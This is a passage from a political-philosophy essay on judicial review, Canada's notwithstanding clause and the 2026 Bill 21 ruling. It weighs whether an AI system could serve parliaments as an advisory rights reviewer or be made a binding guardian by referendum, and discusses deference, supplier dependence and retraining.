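Waldron answers that the notwithstanding clause forces a legislature to misrepresent its position. In a typical dispute, the judges and the legislators all care about Charter rights but disagree about what those rights require. Passing a law "notwithstanding" the Charter suggests that the rights matter less than the Charter says. Goldsworthy himself admitted that this exposes a legislature to the "politically lethal" charge of subverting rights. Waldron concedes that perhaps no wording could avoid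 the difficulty, writing that a legislature is always somewhat at the mercy of what courts publicly declare about rights. If so, the difficulty also affects the weak review he accepts.

He counted Canada as having strong review because legislatures rarely used the clause, but they now use it more often. In 2019 Quebec attached it to a law known as Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) lists later uses by Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario, in laws on transgender youth, strikes and political advertising. Patrick Taillon and Louis-Philippe Lampron, law professors at Université Laval, disagree about whether the clause is being used well. CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause* reports Lampron's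 view that fear of political damage kept governments from using it for years, until somebody broke the taboo. Taillon regards the clause as a compromise between American and British traditions that can restrain judges who go too far.

Voters can still punish a government for using the notwithstanding clause. After a public backlash in 2022, Ontario repealed a law it had shielded with the clause, CTV News reports. But 65 percent of Quebec voters support the ban on religious symbols, according to Maddock's *Judges should stay out of Quebec’s notwithstanding clause fight*, an opinion piece that defends the clause.

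Quebec invoked the clause before any court had ruled on the law. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, the political scientist Emmett Macfarlane (2026), a critic of the law, reads this as an implicit admission that the law was inconsistent with the Charter. Waldron said the clause invites this inference. Quebec's premier at the time, François Legault, tried to avoid it by calling section 33 the "parliamentary sovereignty clause". Lampron objected that the new name made the suspension of rights sound less serious.

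Canada's Supreme Court ruled on the law on 27 November 2026. All seven judges agreed that Quebec had used the clause validly, according to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. They struck down only a requirement that members of Quebec's legislature keep their faces uncovered, which infringed a democratic right that the clause cannot override. Three judges would also have struck down the ban on symbols under a separate guarantee of equality between men and women, because the ban falls most heavily on Muslim women.

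The judges also split four to three in favour of letting courts declare that a shielded law infringes rights, though the law stays in force. Yet the Court made no such declaration about Bill 21. Three judges thought courts had no power to make one, and three others would have made one. Justice Sheilah Martin thought courts had the power, but considered a declaration unnecessary because she would have struck the ban down. Since a majority also thought there was a breach, voting on each question in turn would have produced a declaration. Even judges' advice can therefore depend on how they count their votes.

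The new power makes Canada's treatment of shielded laws resemble Britain's weak review. Saskatchewan's highest court had already taken a similar view in a dispute over school pronouns, as Langlois explains in *UR Pride case*. In Alberta, teachers challenging a law on their strike have asked for a declaration as a fallback, according to law professor Jennifer Koshan. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that lawyers expect the ruling to lead to more challenges to shielded laws.

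| Device | Who gives the warning | What an ordinary majority can do next |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand report on a bill | Attorney-General | Pass the bill |
| British committee report | Members of both Houses | Pass the bill |
| British declaration | Judges | Leave the law in force |
| Finnish committee opinion | Members of parliament | Amend the bill, but seldom pass it unchanged |
| Canadian ruling on an unshielded law | Judges | Restore many laws for five years by invoking section 33 |
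| Canadian declaration on a shielded law | Judges | Keep the law, renewing the shield every five years |

The three judges who opposed declarations thought that issuing them would draw courts into abstract disputes, and worried about hearing only one side. According to Maddock, the Court asked Quebec in writing to argue that any breaches were justified, and Quebec declined because the clause protected the law whatever the judges said. Chief Justice Richard Wagner and two colleagues warned that a declaration "loses much of its persuasive force" when the state declines to defend its law. An AI reviewer would face the same problem if a government ignored its questions.

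### How advisory AI vetting could work

Parliaments mostly use AI for research and clerical work. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system called Ulysses to help sort bills and public comments. In 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented tools to help members search legislative material and draft amendments, along with a chatbot for the public. In its 2024 guidelines, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, advises parliaments to keep people in charge of decisions. No parliament appears to have made an AI report on rights a formal stage in passing a bill.

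The existing systems suggest how an AI adviser might work. Suppose a government introduces a bill to let councils ban amplified sound in town centres so that residents can sleep. Parliament's rules would require every bill to go to the AI system on the day it was introduced, so that ministers could not choose which ones it checked. The system would check the bill again after any significant amendment, because clauses added late get the least scrutiny. It could also review the law once it was in force if citizens reported an unforeseen effect.

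Parliament would publish the system's report within, say, ten days. The report would identify the clause, the right and the people affected, who here might include street preachers, protesters with megaphones, and people who need a voice amplifier because of illness. The sponsors could argue for the clause before the report was final.

Like the Charter, the report should separate the question of whether a law limits a right from the question of whether the limit is justified. People tend to agree more about the first. Almost nobody denies that Quebec's law limits what Muslim teachers may wear, but people disagree about whether a secular state has good enough reasons for the limit. The AI system could answer the first question and set out the arguments on the second without deciding it. Parliament would also publish the system's instructions and version, so that critics could repeat the analysis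 with the instructions worded differently.

A single system doesn't produce dissenting opinions, so Parliament would ask for other readings. It could run a model from another developer, preferably not one the drafters had used, and have its own lawyers write a short opinion. The published report would show where these readings differed. It should not reduce them to a score, because a figure such as "72 percent compatible" would be easy to repeat and hard to argue with.

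The bill's sponsor would then have to reply in writing before the main debate. She might exempt medical devices and daytime protests but keep the restriction on preachers, because the noise is just as loud whatever the message. If she thought the report had misunderstood free expression, she could say so. Legislators would then be offering their own reading of the right, whereas Canada's notwithstanding clause makes them appear to set the right aside.

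Finally, members would vote on the bill, which would need only a simple majority to pass. They could also hold a separate recorded vote on the disputed finding, so that voters could see which members had considered the preachers and disagreed with the system. If the report was late or the system broke down, the bill would go ahead without the report, so that a technical fault could not block a law that nobody had found anything wrong with.

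### How advice can become binding

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) ask whether AI-supported processes should be "bending or binding". They are writing about systems that gather citizens' opinions and summarise where people agree, not about rights review. They argue that people should use the summaries as a compass for understanding themselves and one another, and that binding decisions should stay with people.

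Revel and Pénigaud argue that citizens can see how voting treats them as equals, since each ballot counts once, but cannot see how a language model weighs thousands of written opinions. They add that citizens need someone who can answer for a decision and keep a consistent position, whereas models produce plausible justifications for almost anything. Lastly, they argue that legitimate authority depends on citizens being able to withdraw it, and people may defer blindly to a system they consider superintelligent because they don't feel qualified to resist its judgment.

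The first reason is weaker against a report on rights than against a summary of public opinion. Legislators do not need to know how a model noticed that a noise ban affects people with voice amplifiers, because they can read the clause and check. The worry about deference applies almost as strongly to a report on rights, even when the system has no formal power, because legislators with two hundred clauses to read may simply accept its recommendations.

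A high rate of acceptance would not prove that committee members were deferring to the AI system, just as it would not prove this of judges who sign an AI system's drafts. Parliament could test for deference with a few bills on which its lawyers and the AI system reached opposite conclusions. Randomly chosen committee members would read the two reports without being told who wrote them, and the rest would be told. If members sided with the AI system much more often when they knew which report it had written, they would be deferring to the source and not to the argument.

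Political pressure can also turn advice into a veto. Waldron cites a controversial case from New Zealand in which a bill on health warnings failed after the Attorney-General found it inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. An opposition leader could do similar damage by repeating that "even the computer" thinks a bill violates human rights. Goldsworthy would reply that voters are entitled to punish a government for ignoring advice. That is convincing if voters have weighed the reasons, but less so if they are reacting to a label. In the latter case, the company behind the system would have gained influence without winning any votes.

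Rejecting the advice might become politically easier over time. British judges made only about two declarations a year, so each one attracted attention, whereas a system that examined every bill might produce fifty adverse findings a year. Members and journalists could stop noticing them, as hospital staff stop noticing an alarm that goes off constantly. Canada's experience suggests that this change can happen quickly once governments find that voters will tolerate such rejections. A system that reported only the most serious problems would keep people's attention, but somebody would have to decide which problems were serious.

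Dependence on one supplier would be harder to notice. A parliament that trusted the system might stop hiring human rights lawyers, and after ten years it might have nobody able to competently challenge the system's findings. If an update then changed those findings, members would have no independent way to judge them. If the rules also required a report before any vote, the supplier could stop legislation by withdrawing the service. A parliament could avoid most of this by keeping its own lawyers, holding a copy of each version it used, and paying a second supplier even in years when the first seemed good enough.

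## Whether a popular vote could authorize a binding guardian

A country that wanted more than advice from an AI system could hold a referendum on giving it a veto over laws. Defenders of judicial review already use similar reasoning, arguing that if citizens vote to let judges check their laws, nobody has taken away their say, and a citizen who later loses in court has no reason to feel insulted.

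Dworkin used this reply before Britain had a bill of rights that its courts could enforce. He cited a 1986 poll in which 71 percent of British people thought such a bill would improve their democracy. As González-Ricoy (2013) explains in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, Dworkin did not think a poll settled the matter, but he thought the democratic objection would be self-defeating if the support survived a long public debate.

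The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman gives a fuller version of this argument. In rare periods, he argues, citizens discuss the basic terms of their society at length and reach wide agreement. The rest of the time, most people pay little attention and politicians bargain. A court that enforces what citizens decided in those rare periods protects their considered will from a temporary majority in parliament.

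### Choosing an undemocratic arrangement democratically

Waldron accepts part of this. In *Law and Disagreement* he writes that a people who want constitutional rights should get them. But he distinguishes the reasons for carrying out a proposal from whether the proposal is democratic. If the people voted to try dictatorship, democratic principles might give a reason to let them, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". Popular sovereignty is the principle that a people may choose its own form of government, and democracy is one of the forms it may choose.

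González-Ricoy thinks this is true of political rights, such as the right to vote, but not of other rights. Japan's post-war electoral law was democratic because of its content, even though Japan adopted its new constitution under American occupation. A right to privacy or to a clean environment has no such connection with the form of government. He argues that whether a right of this kind is democratic depends mainly on whether people adopted it democratically.

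González-Ricoy's distinction supports a bill of rights more than a guardian. A referendum might make a privacy right democratic, but the power to overrule the legislature on what privacy means is a power to govern. By his test, voters could not make that power democratic just by approving it. He would probably resist this conclusion, because he counts enforcement by courts as part of what a constitutional right is.

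An undemocratic arrangement does not necessarily wrong the people who chose it. If a guardian wins a referendum by 55 percent to 45, those who voted yes have agreed to give up some of their say. Those who voted no took part on equal terms, so they have the usual reason to accept the decision to create the guardian, but they have not agreed to give up anything. A majority could also vote to disenfranchise a religious minority, and its members would be wronged even though they had voted in the referendum. The guardian is less insulting because it singles nobody out. Still, the 45 percent lose one vote and then have no effective vote on any question the guardian decides. Their equal part in the referendum does not explain why the guardian should settle the law on abortion.

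### Ulysses and his crew

Defenders of courts also say that judges only enforce what the people enacted. Waldron answers that a bill of rights bears on disputes about rights without settling them, and calls its abstract phrases "popularly selected sites" for those disputes. The same problem would arise if voters approved an AI guardian. They might tell it to protect freedom of expression, and years later it might strike down a limit on campaign spending. Some who had voted yes would say they had wanted this, and others would say they had never considered it.

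A more elaborate version compares the people to Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be untied. On this view, a people commits itself to rights while it is calm, and judges hold it to that commitment when it panics.

Waldron answered this comparison in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and returned to it in 2006. He thinks it works only where the earlier decision guards against some failure of reason or will. González-Ricoy gives the example of a smoker who commits herself to paying her partner a small fee for every cigarette. Even when she gives in, she still wants to stop, so the fee helps her do what she thinks best. But suppose a twenty-year-old vegetarian makes her partner promise to throw away any meat she buys, and at forty, after a lot of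 thought, she decides that eating meat is acceptable. If her partner keeps the promise, he is enforcing an opinion she no longer holds. Waldron thinks that citizens who change their minds about what a right requires are in the vegetarian's position, not the smoker's. Panics do happen, but they pass, and a rule delaying legislation would deal with them while leaving the majority in charge.

The crew also had exact orders. Judges have to interpret phrases such as "equal protection", so they contribute judgments of their own.

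Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, accepts both differences but denies that they defeat the argument. He points out that voters don't give legislators exact orders either. If independent judgment made it impossible for a people to govern itself through judges, it would also rule out self-government through a parliament, which Waldron wants to defend. Kis argues that control can come afterwards. Voters can remove legislators at the next election, and a legislature can overrule judges by amending the constitution or by revising the law and sending it back to the court.

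Kis also gives a reason to bind a legislature that doesn't depend on panic or prejudice. An honest party may believe that a popular law violates someone's rights and still support it, because losing the election would bring to power a party that would do more harm. Judges don't face this choice. This is a good reply to Waldron, since a party could face the choice even in a society where everyone cares about rights. But Kis gives no evidence of how often this happens. He also wants amendments to be "quite difficult", so only a large and lasting majority could use the control he describes. A majority of 55 percent would have to keep revising its law until the judges gave way.

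An AI guardian could be more like Ulysses' crew than judges are. Voters could order it to disable any law that takes the vote from adult citizens, cancels an election or lengthens the current parliament's term. Applying such orders would take little judgment, but it would not require an advanced AI system either. An advanced system becomes useful when voters ask it to protect something as general as privacy, but it must then rely on its own judgment.

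### Silence as consent

People who accept that the founders did not settle today's disputes may say that living citizens consent to the court's rulings by leaving the constitution alone. Waldron answers that an amendment usually needs more than a simple majority. Even where a bill of rights is an ordinary statute, as in Britain and New Zealand, its standing in the political culture makes it harder to amend than other statutes.

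In the United States, a constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block one. The thirteen least populous states contain less than 5 percent of the population, so the absence of an amendment is very weak evidence of what most people think.

A failure to amend a constitution can be better evidence of what citizens want where amendment is easier. After the Massachusetts marriage ruling, opponents collected signatures for an amendment to reverse it. To reach the voters, the amendment needed the support of only a quarter of the legislators in two successive sessions. It passed the first vote, but in June 2007 it received 45 votes out of 200, five short. Most citizens probably don't badly want a proposal that cannot win over a quarter of an elected legislature, though they never got to vote on this one.

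### Later generations

If a country held its referendum in 2030, its youngest voters would be 68 in 2080. Everyone younger would live under a guardian they had never had a chance to reject.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Stephen Holmes (1988) asks why the American constitution, ratified two centuries ago, should have such power over people today, and why a minority of them should be able to prevent amendments. As Kis summarises his answer, people can't decide anything together until they have a settled procedure, so founders who fix one make it possible for later generations to act. That is a good reason to inherit elections and a parliament, but not a guardian, since a country can still make decisions without one.

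Rothwell (2025) argues in *Ulysses Rebound* that both sides wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, it matters less that nobody alive voted for the constitution. People do seem to have commitments they never chose, such as those to their parents. But a citizen who accepts that her country is committed to free speech can still ask who should decide whether free speech covers flag-burning.

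Old statutes also bind people who never voted for them, but an ordinary majority can repeal them. Later generations can instead complain that the founders' vote counts for more than theirs. If 52 percent of voters create a guardian and the law requires a two-thirds vote to abolish it, 64 percent of their grandchildren could vote to abolish it and fail. Kaufman and Runnels note that critics of courts see disrespect in supermajority rules as well as in judicial review.

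Thomas Jefferson's remedy, in a 1789 letter to James Madison, was for every constitution and law to lapse after about nineteen years. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time. He did not think a power of repeal was an adequate substitute, because no government is so well designed that the majority can always get its way without obstruction.

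### Citizens chosen by lot

Living citizens could also decide the disputed question themselves. *Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review* (2022) proposes that when the United States Supreme Court and the public are both bitterly divided over a right, a panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot should decide between the reasonable readings of it. The Court would convene such a panel perhaps a few times each decade. Lawyers and judges would list the readings, drawing partly on the Court's majority and dissenting opinions, and the panel could ask for others. After hearing advisers and debating, its members would vote, and their decision would replace the Court's.

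The paper accepts Waldron's complaint against judges but doubts that legislators give citizens' views a more equal hearing than judges do. Even legislators who care only about justice have reason to trade votes. In a simplified example, five representatives must choose among three readings of a right on a social question and three on an economic one. One cares most about the social question, but nobody else shares her first choice on it. Two others, who care most about the economic question, vote for her reading in return for her vote for theirs, and both readings pass three to two. As a result, one of the other social readings never gets a proper hearing. Members of a panel that decides only one question can't trade votes this way.

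In some ways, a panel chosen by lot meets the equal-respect objection better than ratification does. Everyone can vote in a referendum, but only on whether to create an institution, years before the dispute begins. The panel votes on the dispute itself, and its members are alive and subject to the result. If a citizen asks why these people decided and she did not, the answer is that she had the same chance of being picked as anyone else.

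But a chance of having a say is less than actually having one. If the country has 250 million adults and convenes three panels of 151 members each decade, a citizen's chance of serving over sixty years is about one in 92,000. The random draw is also most likely to change the outcome when opinion is closely split. If 52 percent of citizens would favour a reading after hearing the arguments, a panel of 151 would reject it about 31 percent of the time. If 60 percent would favour it, the panel would reject it less than 1 percent of the time.

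The political philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that ordinary citizens would find such a panel any more authoritative than a panel of judges. The paper concedes that the panel's members become experts of a kind, but replies that they are ordinary citizens changed by study, from a wider range of backgrounds than judges. A citizen on the losing side could still object that a claim about what she would think after studying the question is not the same as asking her. She also could not vote out the panel, as she could her representative. Waldron might therefore prefer the panel to the Court but prefer the legislature to both, especially if the legislature could hold a free vote, as the House of Commons did on abortion.

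### What voters would be approving

None of these writers discusses AI guardians, but several of their arguments apply. Voters who create a court cannot foresee its rulings, so unpredictability alone does not make an AI guardian worse than a court. Test results published before the vote would help voters predict its rulings, but they would cover only disputes that somebody had already thought of.

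Retraining the guardian is a bigger problem. When a judge retires, elected politicians usually choose the replacement, and the rest of the court stays. But retraining could change the guardian's answer to every question, and the people who trained it would have more influence over the change than the voters. If tests showed that the new version disagreed with the old one on 12 of 200 past cases, it would be unclear whether voters who approved the old version had also approved the new one.

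Kis, discussing direct popular votes on policy, imagines a voting machine that now and then, at random, counts yes votes as no and no votes as yes. It treats all voters alike, but it insults them, because they meant their votes to count in a particular way. Someone who voted for a guardian because it had protected tenants in the tests, and later found that an update had reversed those findings, would have a similar complaint. She might have the same complaint about a legislator who changed his mind, but she could vote against him at the next election.

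The country could hold a referendum on every version, but developers may update a system several times a year, and few people would study each update. Parliament could instead approve new versions by simple majority, but a government might then pick a version that would uphold its latest bill. A rule that new versions take effect only after the next general election would make this harder, but it would also delay the correction of serious mistakes.

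### Terms for a guardian

Voters could attach conditions to their approval. Some conditions would let an ordinary majority undo a finding sooner than others, which affects whether the guardian would still have final authority.

| Condition | When an ordinary majority could undo a finding | Effect on the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses after ten years unless voters renew it | When its term ends | Binding until then |
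| Voters may dismiss it in a referendum every ten years | When they dismiss it | Binding between votes |
| Parliament may abolish it by simple majority | At once, by abolishing it | Binding only while parliament is unwilling to abolish it |
| Parliament may reject a single finding by simple majority | At once | An adviser |
| The public helps to write its principles | Never | Binding |

An expiry date is better than a right to hold a repeat vote, because the guardian ends if nobody acts. Its supporters have to win a majority again to keep it, and cannot claim that inaction is consent. The law would also have to specify what happens to the statutes the guardian had disabled. If they stayed disabled after it expired, parliament would need to pass them again.

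A weakness of both conditions is that voters must judge all the rulings together. Suppose five voters are deciding whether to keep a guardian that has made three rulings. Ana agrees with the first and second, Ben with the first and third, and Chen with the second and third. Dina and Emil disagree with all three. Ana, Ben and Chen each agree with most of the rulings, so the guardian survives by three votes to two, even though three of the five voters oppose each ruling. Elections have the same flaw, since a party can win although most voters reject each of its policies. But a parliament can repeal a single unpopular law, whereas these voters can reverse a ruling only by dismissing the guardian.

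If a simple majority can abolish the guardian, the guardian does not legally have final authority. In practice, a government might hesitate to abolish it over one ruling, because that would remove every protection the guardian offered and opponents would accuse the government of attacking rights. Canadian governments hesitated for years to use their much narrower notwithstanding clause. But a government willing to take that step could abolish the guardian, pass its law, and restore the guardian on the same day, which would make the guardian little more than an adviser.

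Only the power to reject individual findings clearly makes the guardian an adviser. If parliament had to wait a year before rejecting a finding, the guardian would have a veto for that year. Voters who wanted protection against panic might reasonably choose this, since Waldron himself thinks a delay is enough for that purpose.

Public input into the guardian's principles might make its findings more acceptable, but it would not give citizens a say in any particular dispute. If a thousand citizens agreed that the guardian should protect religious freedom and equality between the sexes, they would have written something much like a bill of rights, and the guardian would still decide whether a teacher may wear a headscarf.

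A panel of citizens chosen by lot could answer a disputed question about rights, such as the one raised by a ban on headscarves for teachers, and the AI system could apply the answer to later bills. The system would then be carrying out a fairly exact instruction from citizens, as Ulysses' crew did when they kept him tied to the mast. It would still have to judge whether a ban on headscarves for court clerks raised the same question, so the law would need to let people appeal that judgment to a new panel. The panels would then have final authority.
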